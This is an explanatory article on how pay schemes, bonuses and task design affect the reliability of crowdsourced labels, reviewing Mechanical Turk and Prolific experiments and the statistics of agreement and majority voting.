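# Reward and task design in crowdsourced labelling: do simple incentives give reliable labels?

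## How paid labelling works and what makes a label reliable

Crowdsourced labelling means splitting a large classification job into many small tasks and paying people on the internet to do them. A task might ask whether a photograph contains a bicycle, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two summaries is better. The answers are labels, which are used to train a machine-learning system to give similar answers. The attraction is mostly low cost. Workers typically earn a few cents a question, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018). They are also easier to reach than trained in-house staff, but their answers vary more and tend to be less accurate.

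On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for paid labelling, a "requester" posted a task and paid a "worker" to do it. Amazon launched the service in 2005 and at one point counted more than 500,000 workers on it, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). It closed for good on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its rules still matter for interpreting research on pay and label quality, because many of the experiments were run there.

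### One task, from posting to payment

Suppose a requester has 10,000 street photographs and wants to know which show a bicycle. On Mechanical Turk, each photograph became a separate task, so hundreds of workers could label different photographs at the same time. Amazon used a job of this size to explain the system. The requester wrote a title and description, then set the reward, the time limit and the number of workers who should label each photograph.

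Workers browsed a list of tasks and could preview one before accepting it. Amazon warned that they would skip a task if the reward looked too small for the effort. This complicates the experiments on pay, because a higher reward can change who takes the task as well as how carefully they do it.

When a worker accepted a task, they received their own assignment and a timer started. A worker who could not do the task properly could return it with no effect on their rating. Otherwise they chose "bicycle" or "no bicycle" and submitted the answer, and the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. The worker received the reward on approval, and if the requester did nothing, the system approved the work automatically. Amazon's *FAQs* gave requesters broad grounds for rejection: they could reject work if they believed that the answer was wrong, that the worker had not completed the task correctly,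 or that the worker had not followed the instructions. Amazon did not judge disputes. A worker who objected could write to the requester but might not get a reply. The requester could also choose to pay a bonus on top of the reward.

A worker whose assignment was rejected lost the reward and also got a lower approval rating, the percentage of their submitted assignments that requesters had approved. Requesters could exclude everyone below a threshold, and Amazon gave 95% as an example. The rating was a crude filter, however. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a page of technical documentation, explains that the system showed a rating of 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions, since a single rejection would otherwise change the figure by several points. New workers therefore passed any threshold unless the requester also required a minimum number of approved tasks. Because unreviewed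 work ended up approved, a high rating could also partly reflect work that no requester had checked.

Prolific, a rival that is still running, has much the same cycle. Its *Reviewing submissions and rewards* ties payment to approval, which is automatic after 21 days if the requester has not acted. But its rules on refusing payment are tighter. Prolific tells requesters to pay anyone who completed the study and provided data unless specific grounds for rejection apply, and to keep rejections to a minimum, because it removes participants who collect too many. So the threat of not being paid, which is a large part of the incentive in a simple reward, differs between platforms.

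### Paying for effort that nobody can see

The simplest payment scheme is a piece rate, a fixed payment for each completed task. A quota pays only when the worker finishes a whole set of tasks. An accuracy bonus is extra pay that depends on the measured quality of the work. For example, a requester might budget one dollar for a worker to label twenty photographs. At a piece rate of five cents, a worker who stops after fifteen photographs earns 75 cents. Under a quota of one dollar for all twenty, the same worker earns nothing. With an accuracy bonus, the requester might pay three cents a photograph and add the remaining 40 cents if the worker gets at least 90% of the checked answers right.

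None of these arrangements pays for care directly. Looking closely at a photograph takes time and attention, but the requester sees only the answer. At one cent a photograph, a worker who spends ten seconds on each earns $3.60 an hour, and one who spends three seconds earns $12, so hurrying pays better if nobody checks. The requester cannot detect hurrying from a single answer, because a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

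Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (the requester) pays an agent (the worker) for effort that is a burden to the agent and hidden from the principal, so pay can depend only on imperfect signs of that effort. A smaller problem is that the worker has to trust the requester to approve honest work and pay the promised bonus, and on Mechanical Turk the requester decided both.

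Effort is also only part of what makes an answer good. Jin and colleagues separate a worker's motivation, which governs effort and honesty, from expertise. In one of their examples, workers must sort pictures of dogs into 120 breeds, and a golden retriever is easy to confuse with a Labrador. Someone who has never learned the difference will not see it by looking more carefully, though they might look it up if the pay made that worthwhile. A task is effort-responsive if more effort produces better work, and the case for more sophisticated payment schemes is weak for tasks that are not effort-responsive.

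A requester's most direct sign of a worker's effort comes from gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows. The requester can put them in an entry quiz or hide them among the real questions. Amazon's *Tutorial* on the subject had requesters post tasks with known answers, record each worker's score, and admit only workers who scored at least 80% to later tasks.

A short test of this kind is poor at separating accurate workers from inaccurate ones. If the test has ten gold questions and the pass mark is eight, a worker whose true accuracy is 80% passes only about 68% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 60% still passes about 17% of the time. A longer test separates them better but costs more, because the requester pays for answers it already has. Choosing good gold questions is also difficult. Failing a worker halfway through a job is expensive too, because, as Jin and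 colleagues point out, platforms typically discard all of that worker's answers and other workers have to redo them.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Gold questions need known answers, and most items don't have them, so requesters usually have two people label the same items and compare the results. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two labellers, or one labeller on two occasions, give the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They both choose "statement" for 20 and both choose "request" for 50, so the agreement rate is 70%.

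Some of that agreement is luck, and how much depends on how common each label is. If 95% of the utterances are statements, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them. An observed rate of 90%, which looks excellent, would then be slightly worse than chance. The standard correction takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

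(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, a common version, estimates chance agreement from how often each person used each label. For the pair who agreed on 70%, chance agreement is 54%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Labels are reliable if they come out the same when someone repeats the labelling, so agreement is evidence of reliability. Labels are valid if they measure what the requester wants to know. High agreement suggests that the guidelines are clear and the results reproducible (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*), but the labels can still be wrong.

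Two workers can agree on most labels and still get many of them wrong. Suppose that 100 of the bicycle photographs include 40 with a bicycle, 30 with a motor scooter but no bicycle, and 30 with neither. The instructions are loose, and both workers count scooters as bicycles. Their only other errors are three missed bicycles each, never the same ones. They therefore agree on 94 photographs and disagree on 6. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.86, high enough to hide the problem. Yet each worker labels only 67 photographs correctly, and 30 of the 94 labels they agree on are wrong. Artstein and Poesio make the same point with two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both objectively mistaken.

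Low agreement is easier to interpret, at least for questions with one correct answer. If two labellers differ, one of them is wrong or the labelling scheme does not fit the material. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity, but not sufficient. On matters of taste, two people who disagree about whether a jacket is fashionable may both be reporting honestly, so a requester who treats their disagreement as carelessness may penalise honest answers.

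### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

Rather than trying to get a perfect label from one person, a requester can buy several labels for each item and keep the most common one, the majority vote. Suppose three workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The vote is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
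- exactly two right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384

The total is 0.896, so a majority vote of three mediocre labels is right about 90% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for any odd number of workers. Five such workers reach about 94% and seven about 97%, so each extra pair adds less than the one before. If each worker is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. The principle goes back to Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem, which Ramírez (2021), in *Strategies for addressing performance concerns and bias*, restates for crowdsourcing. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that a requester could get reliable labels for any task, at any pay that attracts better-than-random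 workers, by hiring enough of them.

One reason to doubt a majority vote is that workers differ in skill. Sheng and colleagues analyse three workers whose accuracies are evenly spaced around a middle value. If the accuracies are 75%, 80% and 85%, the vote is right about 90% of the time, which is better than the best worker alone. If they are 65%, 80% and 95%, the vote is right about 91% of the time, and the requester would do better to rely on the best worker alone, if they knew who that was. Statistical methods can help identify that worker. The model in *Whose Vote Should Count More* jointly estimates each image's label and difficulty and each labeller's expertise, and it beat majority voting on both simulated and real data.

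Shared errors reduce the accuracy of a majority vote more than independent errors do. If three workers are each right 80% of the time but all make the same mistake on one photograph in ten, perhaps because of the scooters, each must be right about 89% of the time on the rest. If their errors on those photographs are independent, the vote gets about 97% of them right, which is 87% of the whole set. Adding workers cannot raise the total above 90%, because everyone still gets the remaining tenth wrong. If the workers share all their errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, so the requester pays for three labels and gets the accuracy of one.

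Jin and colleagues state that crowd answers are not independent. Confusing instructions and hard images are two causes, and AI use is now another, because three workers who consult the same model in effect give one answer. Mint cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland which found that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete tasks.

### From labels to a model's behaviour

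Labelling errors matter because models learn from them. To train a chatbot, a company may show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. Each answer is a preference label. The company uses many of these labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs and is adjusted until the ones people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the raters' judgements also affect answers that no rater saw. Random errors mostly make the raters' preferences harder to learn. In simpler classification tasks, Sheng and colleagues flipped correct labels at random and found that models trained on noisier labels were less accurate. When the labels were no better than coin tosses, adding data did not help. Shared errors are worse because they can teach the model a false preference. If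 raters in a hurry pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the chatbot can learn to make its answers needlessly long.

A requester who wants to prevent such errors can change the pay or the task. Ramírez lists compensation and instructions among the choices a requester has to make, and says that getting a task right still takes trial and error. Two claims would make the job much easier if they held up. The first is that simple pay is enough, so that a plain piece rate with light checking yields labels about as good as those from a more elaborate scheme. The second is that simple tasks matter more than pay. If so, a requester should spend time rewriting the question rather than adjusting the bonus formula.

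## Paying more for each task: the 2009 Mechanical Turk experiments

The claim that simple pay is enough draws heavily on two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In *Financial incentives and the performance of crowds*, Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers who earned more per task completed more tasks but did not do them better. Switching from a piece rate to a quota, however, produced better work for less money. On this evidence, a requester who is unhappy with the labels is more likely to improve them by changing what workers must do to earn the reward than by changing its size.

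### Sorting traffic photographs

For one of the tasks, Duncan Watts, a sociologist then at Columbia University and Yahoo Research, downloaded pictures that traffic cameras took two seconds apart and paid people to put jumbled batches back in order. He described the task in a lecture that The Pennsylvania Gazette reported in *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. The task suits an experiment on pay because the experimenter knows the true order and can score every answer. It is harder than it sounds because consecutive pictures look almost the same when traffic is crawling.

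Watts and his colleague assigned people to one of three pay levels without telling them, and also varied the difficulty of the task. The amount of work people agreed to do rose linearly with pay, but their accuracy did not measurably change. People who were already sorting the pictures badly sorted more of them badly when they were paid more.

It is not entirely clear what the extra money was for. The Gazette calls it a bonus for more accurate work, while Mason and Watts present their result as being about how much workers were paid. If the money depended on accuracy, workers had a direct reason to be careful, and that incentive made no difference. If they got it for every batch regardless of accuracy, the result is much less surprising, because they would not have earned more by taking extra care.

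The experiment is also weak evidence about tasks where more effort improves accuracy. Looking harder at two nearly identical pictures of a traffic jam may not help much, and if it doesn't, no payment scheme will improve accuracy.

### Why more money might not buy more care

Mason and Watts explain the result by anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. On their account, workers judge what a task is worth by its reward, so someone paid ten cents comes to see it as ten-cent work, doesn't feel generously paid and tries no harder than someone paid one cent. Their evidence is that workers on higher pay put a higher value on their work.

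That comparison suggests that pay changed what workers thought the task was worth, but it isn't evidence that this change cancelled out the extra motivation. A more direct test would hold the reward fixed and change the anchor, for instance by telling some workers that similar tasks usually pay less. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain why workers on higher pay did more tasks if they were no more motivated. Perhaps they decided whether to do another batch by comparing the reward with other uses of their time, and decided how careful to be based on what they felt they owed.

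A simpler explanation doesn't rely on psychology. Under a piece rate, workers earn more by hurrying if nobody checks their answers, and doubling the rate doubles that gain. A raise therefore gives them more reason to move on to the next photograph instead of lingering over the current one. They would then do more work, of the same or slightly worse quality.

### Quota against piece rate

Mason and Watts also compared a quota with a piece rate for equivalent work and found that the quota produced better work for less money. They call this counterintuitive but note that earlier laboratory studies had found similar results.

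An invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose a requester wants someone to type out the ten lines of a receipt, two of which are smudged. At one cent a line, a worker who types the eight clear lines and leaves earns eight cents and gives up only two. If the requester instead pays eight cents only for the whole receipt, a worker who leaves after the clear lines gives up all eight cents. The worker now has a good reason to work out the smudged lines, and the requester pays eight cents for the full receipt instead of ten.

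Paying by quota depends on the requester being able to tell a finished receipt from one the worker has padded with guesses, which is difficult in most labelling jobs. A worker can finish a set of twenty bicycle photographs by clicking at random, so a quota on its own rewards reaching the end and may encourage a tired worker to rush the last few. Quotas are better suited to jobs where workers tend to skip the hard parts and gaps are easy to see. They also move risk onto the worker.

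### Who takes the task, how much they do and how well they do it

Raising the reward for a task can change who accepts it, how much of it they do, and how well they do it. These effects are hard to separate in experiments that let people stop whenever they like. Suppose ten careful workers are right 90% of the time and ten hasty ones 70%. At a low reward, everyone labels ten photographs, and 80% of the labels are correct. When the requester raises the reward, the hasty workers, who earn the most per hour, stay for thirty photographs each, while the careful ones still stop at ten. Overall accuracy falls to 75%, although each worker is as accurate as before.

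There is fairly good evidence that pay affects who takes part. Aksoy and Nevo (2025) studied the reservation wages of people on Prolific, meaning the lowest pay at which each would accept a study. They found that the level of pay significantly affected who took part, which can bias the sample. Qiu, Lie and Austin (2023), who built a system called *Calpric* for labelling the privacy policies of phone apps, saw the same effect when they tried to hire law students. At $20 an hour they recruited three in four weeks, so they raised the offer to $31 to get the ten they wanted.

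Pay can also affect who finishes a task. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, cite earlier work in which higher pay reduced the number of people who dropped out partway. This helps requesters but makes it harder to measure how pay affects quality. If low pay drives away the people who would have done the worst work, the results from those who remain can make low pay look better than it is.

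Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) criticised earlier studies for this kind of self-selection. Their own experiment varied both the pay and whether the task seemed to help other people. Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work?*, list that experiment with Mason and Watts's among the studies in which higher pay brought more work but not better work. More than one experiment therefore supports the 2009 pattern, but self-selection is a reason for caution about the size of any effect, or about concluding that there was none.

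### Telling workers what the task is for

Pay may mainly increase the quantity of work, so Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested whether a sense of purpose improves its quality. They studied 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, none of whom knew they were in an experiment. Workers clicked on the centre of every cell in a series of medical images. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. Everyone earned ten cents for the first image, nine for the second and so on down to two cents, and could stop after any image.

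Chandler and Kapelner assigned each worker one of three descriptions of the task after the worker had accepted it, so the description could not affect who accepted. They told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, and thanked them. They told a second group only that they were marking "objects of interest". They told a third group the same, but also warned them that nobody would keep their work and gave them the option of leaving.

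| Description of the task | Finished at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, to help researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| No purpose given | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| No purpose, work discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

Giving workers a purpose had roughly the same effect as raising pay had in Mason and Watts's experiments. Workers who thought they were helping researchers were more likely to start than those who got no explanation, and about 23% more likely to label five or more images. The evidence that they were also more accurate is thin. Their accuracy was 2.5 points higher in the table, which counts each worker equally, but only 0.7 points higher in a regression that counts each labelled image, a difference well within chance. Among American workers the improvement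 was 3.9 points, which was statistically significant only after Chandler and Kapelner controlled for factors such as age and the time of day.

Telling workers that their labels would be thrown away cut accuracy by 7.2 points in the same regression, though it did not clearly reduce how much they did. The table shows a gap of only 3.7 points, but it gives a worker who labelled one image as much weight as one who labelled fifty. The larger figure is more relevant to a requester, who is buying labelled images. It may still be too small, because more people in this group gave up before finishing an image, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that those who left would have done worse than those who stayed.

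The drop in accuracy among workers whose labels were discarded may have more to do with the lack of checking than with the task feeling pointless. In the follow-up survey, they did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers who got no explanation did. But they knew that nobody would check their labels, which Chandler and Kapelner say removes any incentive to mark the cells carefully. Even so, these workers took considerable care, marking 88% of the cells within a looser five-pixel limit.

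The experiment also shows why a higher volume of labels can come with lower quality. Accuracy was 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth than on the first five. The rate had fallen to two cents by then, but the drop can't be attributed to pay alone. These workers may also have been tired, and Chandler and Kapelner suspect that people who label very many images work too fast. A higher rate could also reduce the amount of work done by people who aim to earn a set amount. Sixteen workers stopped at exactly one dollar, which took them 32 images, while none stopped at 98 cents.

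Chandler and Kapelner suggest that people will accept lower wages for meaningful work, citing the hourly pay in the table. I find the other two effects more convincing. The differences in hourly pay are not statistically significant, and they partly follow from the declining rate, because anyone who labels more images earns less per image on average.

### How low the reward can go

Very low pay can still produce unreliable labels. Before settling on a reward for their privacy-policy task, Qiu and colleagues tested several on passages that already had labels from earlier projects. When the pay came to less than $1 an hour, the agreement rate among workers was 31.9%. At $5.20 an hour it was 76.0%, and at $13 it was 77.0%. Raising pay above $5.20 did not improve accuracy.

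The results suggest that quality drops sharply below a certain reward and changes little above it. Above that level, raising the reward is poor value, since going from $5.20 to $13 multiplies the cost by 2.5 and raises agreement by one percentage point. For the price of two labels at the higher rate, a requester could collect five at the lower rate and take a majority vote, which improves quality much more than the higher reward does if the workers' mistakes are independent.

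But this was only a quick calibration. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many workers or passages they used at each pay level, and they give no figures between $1 and $5.20. The floor could be almost anywhere in that range, or quality may rise gradually with pay instead. It is also unclear whether the low rate made the same workers careless or attracted different ones.

The pay floor probably differs from task to task. Chandler and Kapelner's workers averaged about $1.40 an hour, not far above the level at which agreement collapsed in the privacy-policy trial, yet they still found 91% of the cells. Clicking on visible objects is easier than working out whether a legal sentence permits data sharing. The floor also depends on what workers can earn elsewhere, which changes over time. A requester can use Qiu and colleagues' method, trying a few rewards on items with known labels, to find the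 floor for their own task instead of reusing the published figure.

### Whether the pay seems fair

Ye and colleagues thought that pay might affect quality through whether workers feel fairly treated. They started from equity theory, the idea that people adjust their effort to match what they get for it. They paid 77 American workers $0.40 and another 75 workers $1.00 for a task they estimated would take eight minutes, or about $3 and $7.50 an hour. One rate was below and the other above the $6 an hour that workers typically considered fair, a figure they took from *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues.

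Everyone did the same two tasks, so differences in how much work people chose to do could not affect the results. In one, they had two minutes to click a green button as many times as they could while it swapped places with two decoys. The other tested whether they were reading the instructions. After two screens of ordinary questions, they saw a third that looked the same, but its instructions were to ignore the question and click on the title.

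Higher pay did not directly improve performance on either the button-clicking task or the reading test. It did make people feel more fairly paid, with an average rating of 3.59 out of 5 against 2.92 for lower pay, and people who felt more fairly paid clicked the button more often. Ye and colleagues conclude that higher pay improved performance on the clicking task indirectly, by making people feel more fairly paid. They found no such link for the reading test, which 82% of people passed.

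The raise had a statistically significant indirect effect on clicks through perceived fairness, but it was too small to matter much to a requester. The raise lifted perceived fairness by about three-quarters of a point, and each point went with 5.6 more clicks, which comes to about four clicks on an average of 147. Among people who felt equally fairly paid, however, those on the higher rate clicked about eight fewer times. Overall, the better-paid group did no better at the work, clicking 3.6 fewer times, a difference small enough to be chance. They were more satisfied with the experience, which is a reason to pay people properly.

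The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Ye and colleagues asked workers about fairness after the tasks, rather than randomising their sense of it, and one of the statements was "My payment is justified given my performance." Someone who had just clicked the button 180 times might well agree more readily than someone who had managed 100. The researchers also offered one pay level at a time, on different weekday mornings, so the two groups may have differed in ways that were not measured. Finally, the clicking task is closer to a test of speed than to the judgement that most labelling requires.

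The fairness ratings are more useful as a check on anchoring. Workers who got $1.00 clearly felt more fairly paid than those who got $0.40, which should not have happened if their sense of what a task is worth had risen fully in step with the reward. Anchoring was therefore at most partial here. Since the better-paid workers still performed no better, anchoring does not seem to be needed to explain why a raise fails to improve quality.

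*Are We The Baddies?* (2025), a preprint about online research samples, argues that researchers who complain about careless participants may be getting the data they deserve, and that adequate pay would show people that their answers matter. Mason and Watts also thought that workers take pay as a sign of what their work is worth, but the preprint predicts that this sign will make them more careful. It argues for good practice and does not test that prediction.

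### Results that point the other way

Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, tested several compensation schemes on Mechanical Turk workers and measured effort and attention. The level and the structure of pay each had substantial effects on performance. This supports Mason and Watts's finding that the form of payment matters, but contradicts their finding that the amount doesn't affect quality.

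*Crowd IQ*, another study of Mechanical Turk, found that paying too little and paying too much both affected performance. If quality rises with pay up to a point and then falls, some of the null results may be misleading. Two pay levels on opposite sides of the peak could produce similar quality, making it look as if pay had no effect. This could have happened in the fairness experiment, where the gap was 60 cents, and it could also happen with three levels if they were badly spaced.

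Evidence from outside labelling is closer to the 2009 result. *Paying participants* used two existing datasets and found no difference in data quality between paid and unpaid undergraduates, or between unpaid members of the community and Mechanical Turk workers. Payment seemed more useful for recruiting people faster and from more varied backgrounds. But the groups may have had different reasons for taking part, so these comparisons are weaker evidence of what would happen if a requester raised the reward for the same people.

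The evidence is also dated, because most of these experiments used Mechanical Turk, whose workforce has since changed. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, set out to demonstrate the platform's data-quality problem by giving people there and on two rival platforms, Prolific and Connect, 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with both statements in a pair is probably not reading them. Where many workers answer like that, a higher piece rate mostly pays them more for the same careless answers, and a requester would do better to find different workers first.

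I think the 2009 result holds up better as a warning against expecting an unconditional raise to fix careless work than as a general law. Ye and colleagues also found that a raise did not improve performance, but they cite Ho and colleagues (2015), who found that extra pay can improve quality when more effort leads to better work and the increase is large enough for workers to notice.

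## Bonuses for accuracy: when they raise quality and when they do not

Unlike a raise, which goes to careful and careless workers alike, an accuracy bonus pays extra only for good work, so it should give workers a reason to take care. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tried such bonuses on four Mechanical Turk tasks. The bonuses improved proofreading and picture comparison, but made no clear difference to transcribing handwriting or accented speech. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus works when extra effort improves the answer and the bonus is large enough to be worth the effort.

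### A dollar for finding typos

For the proofreading task, Ho and colleagues planted 20 common spelling mistakes in each article, which ran 500 to 700 words. Workers had to enter each typo, its line number and the correct spelling. The researchers could therefore score everyone's work exactly, though the workers did not know this.

All workers saw the same preview and the same offer of 50 cents. The researchers assigned them to groups at random only after they had accepted, so the terms could not affect who took the task. One group heard nothing about a bonus, another learned that everyone would get an extra dollar, and a third group would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. The researchers also guaranteed half the workers in each group their base pay if they found at least one typo, which took almost no work because the first typo came before line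 3.

A thousand workers completed the task. Among those with no guarantee, which is the normal situation on Mechanical Turk, workers with the accuracy bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. The unconditional dollar produced the same gain, but the requester paid $1.50 a worker, compared with $0.97 for the accuracy bonus, which fewer than half of the workers earned. Compared with base pay alone, each extra typo found cost about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

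The statistical evidence for these gains is modest. If the bonuses had no effect, gains this large would turn up about 4% of the time in each case, just inside the usual 5% limit. But Ho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double both figures and put them over the limit. Ho and colleagues also ran the accuracy bonus again with new workers and got a gain of 1.2 typos, which makes the result more convincing.

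They did not compare the bonus with hiring a second proofreader. Suppose a worker on base pay finds 12 of the 20 typos and the bonus raises that to 13.3. Two workers on base pay cost $1.00, three cents more than one worker with the bonus. If they miss typos independently, they will find 16.8 between them. In practice, both would tend to miss the less obvious typos, so they would find fewer than that, but the second worker has to add only 1.3 to match the bonus. A requester who can combine several people's work should therefore compare a bonus with hiring more workers, as well as with a raise.

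### Fear of rejection as an incentive

Guaranteeing base pay reduced the number of typos workers found by 1.5 when there was no bonus and by 1.3 when everyone got the extra dollar. It made no significant difference when workers had to earn the dollar.

Ho and colleagues infer that ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk already works somewhat like an accuracy bonus. Workers know that a requester can reject bad work, but they rarely know how good their work has to be, so they take some care to avoid rejection. This would also explain why the unconditional dollar helped, since a worker with $1.50 at stake has more to lose from a rejection than one with 50 cents. Mason and Watts found no such benefit from higher pay. Ho and colleagues suggest this may be because the instructions in that study had already given workers an idea of the standard they had to meet.

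The guarantee may also have made the standard seem low, because a requester who promises to pay for one typo seems not to want many more. Workers may have relaxed for that reason, rather than because their pay was guaranteed.

Fear of rejection also doesn't fully explain why the unconditional dollar helped, because the dollar seems to have helped even workers whose pay was guaranteed. The reported averages imply that, among these workers, those who got the dollar found about 1.5 more typos than those who did not, though Ho and colleagues do not test this difference. The workers may not have quite believed the guarantee, or they may have worked harder because they felt well paid, as Ye and colleagues would expect.

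If fear of rejection does matter, an unconditional raise should improve quality less on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk. Prolific has tighter rules on rejecting work, so its workers should have less to fear. A requester there who wanted more careful work would then have more reason to offer an explicit bonus.

### Setting the bar and the amount

In a second round of proofreading, Ho and colleagues varied what workers had to do to earn the $1 bonus. Some of the 585 workers were offered no bonus, while others had to find at least five typos, or 25%, 75% or 100% of the typos that other workers found. The 75% group found 1.2 more typos than the group with no bonus, and the 25% group found 1.1 more, although the second gain was not statistically significant. The 100% group did not differ significantly from either the 75% group or the group with no bonus. Some workers in the 100% group may have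 decided that they could not earn the bonus.

Workers who had to find five typos to earn a bonus did surprisingly badly. They found 1.9 fewer typos than workers who had to find 25% of what others found, even though the two thresholds were practically the same. The article had 20 typos, so the 25% threshold could never be more than five. The figures also imply that the five-typo group found about 0.8 fewer typos than workers with no bonus, though Ho and colleagues do not report a test of that difference.

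One explanation is that workers in the 25% group did not know how many typos there were, so they aimed too high, to be safe. Workers who had to find five knew when they had done enough. They found typos just as far down the page, so they did not stop at five, but they may have read less closely. A requester can keep the same uncertainty in a labelling job by basing the bonus on hidden gold questions, because workers who don't know which answers count have to take care over all of them.

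Ho and colleagues then kept the threshold at 75% and varied the bonus. Five cents made little or no difference, while 50 cents and a dollar both led to better work. Across the 451 workers in this comparison, each additional dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found. The researchers also see diminishing returns, with only a small improvement between 50 cents and a dollar, though they do not report a separate test of that difference. If half of all workers earn the bonus, raising it from 50 cents to a dollar increases the added cost per worker from 25 cents to 50.

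These two comparisons are not independent evidence. To save money, the researchers ran them together, and both comparisons use the same no-bonus group and the same group that could earn a dollar at the 75% threshold. If the workers in either group were unrepresentative by chance, both comparisons would be distorted.

### Spotting the difference

Workers in the proofreading experiments learned about the bonus only after they had accepted the task, so they may have worked harder because they were pleasantly surprised. Gilchrist and colleagues had found a similar effect on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs, where workers who expected $3 an hour and then got $4 did better work than those who had expected $4.

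To test this, Ho and colleagues had to tell some workers about their pay in advance without letting better pay attract different people. They first paid workers five cents each to agree to receive notices about future tasks. They then randomly assigned 800 of these workers to four versions of a task, 200 to each, and showed each worker only that version. About the same number finished each version. The groups could still have differed somewhat, because workers could decline the task and a better offer might have appealed to different people.

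Workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures and decided whether the two pictures in each pair were identical, which was true of ten pairs. One group got 50 cents and another got $1.50. A third accepted the task for 50 cents and then learned that they would get another dollar regardless of how well they did. The fourth knew from the start that they would get 50 cents, plus a dollar if they judged at least 80% of the pairs correctly. Someone who guessed every answer would have only about a 0.6% chance of getting the required 16 or more right.

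Both groups guaranteed $1.50 did better than the group paid 50 cents, and whether the extra dollar came as a surprise made no significant difference. The workers who had to earn the dollar did better than all three other groups. This is stronger evidence for accuracy bonuses than the proofreading result, where the conditional and unconditional dollar led to the same improvement. In the picture task, the condition also saved the requester money whenever a worker failed to meet it.

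The comparison rules out surprise as the reason higher pay helped, but not gratitude or a sense of fair treatment. Workers who knew they would get $1.50 could also have felt that such a generous requester deserved more care.

### Where the bonus made no difference

A $1 bonus did not significantly improve accuracy when 220 workers transcribed two passages of handwriting. Workers offered the bonus had to get 90% of the words right in one of the passages, without knowing which one the researchers would check. Workers with no bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. On the harder passage, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

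Bonuses did not significantly improve speech transcription, even though workers had room to do better. Ho and colleagues asked 400 workers to transcribe ten short clips of people with strong accents, chosen to be difficult. Workers without a bonus got 75.4% of the words right. The researchers offered other groups a dollar for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% on five of the clips, and none did significantly better. The 85% group was more accurate than the group without a bonus on 52 of the 97 words and less accurate on 44, about what chance would produce.

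Ho and colleagues suggest that ability was the limit. Someone who cannot make out a word in an unfamiliar accent may do no better on the fifth hearing, even with a dollar at stake. For a task like this, recruiting people who know the accent or giving workers practice might help more than a bonus. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who check AI-written text for factual errors. Raters working without AI help in both waves of experiments were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice, though some of that gain could reflect who stayed in the pool.

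### Testing whether effort helps

Proofreading and spotting differences between pictures seem to be effort-responsive, meaning that more effort produces better work. The two transcription tasks do not, at least in the versions Ho and colleagues used. The researchers could not measure effort directly, so they used the time each worker spent as a proxy. Among workers with no bonus, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. Time and accuracy were not significantly related in the two transcription tasks.

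One suggestion is for the requester to run a small pilot at a fixed rate, using tasks with known answers, and plot the time each worker spends against the quality of their work. If slower workers do clearly better, an accuracy bonus may be worth trying. If they don't, the requester should probably save the money.

The test is useful because measuring the effect of a bonus directly takes many workers. Ho and colleagues had about 170 workers in each proofreading group and barely detected a gain of 1.3 typos. A requester with a pilot of 30 workers has little chance of detecting such an effect, but may well see a strong relationship between time spent and quality.

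But the evidence for the test is a pattern across only four tasks. The bonus helped on two that involved searching for something easy to overlook and didn't help on two that involved transcription, so the searching might explain the difference. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is not causal. They also cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, which found that performance pay tended to help on tasks where effort improves results, such as remembering things or clerical work. That makes the explanation more plausible but does not validate the time test.

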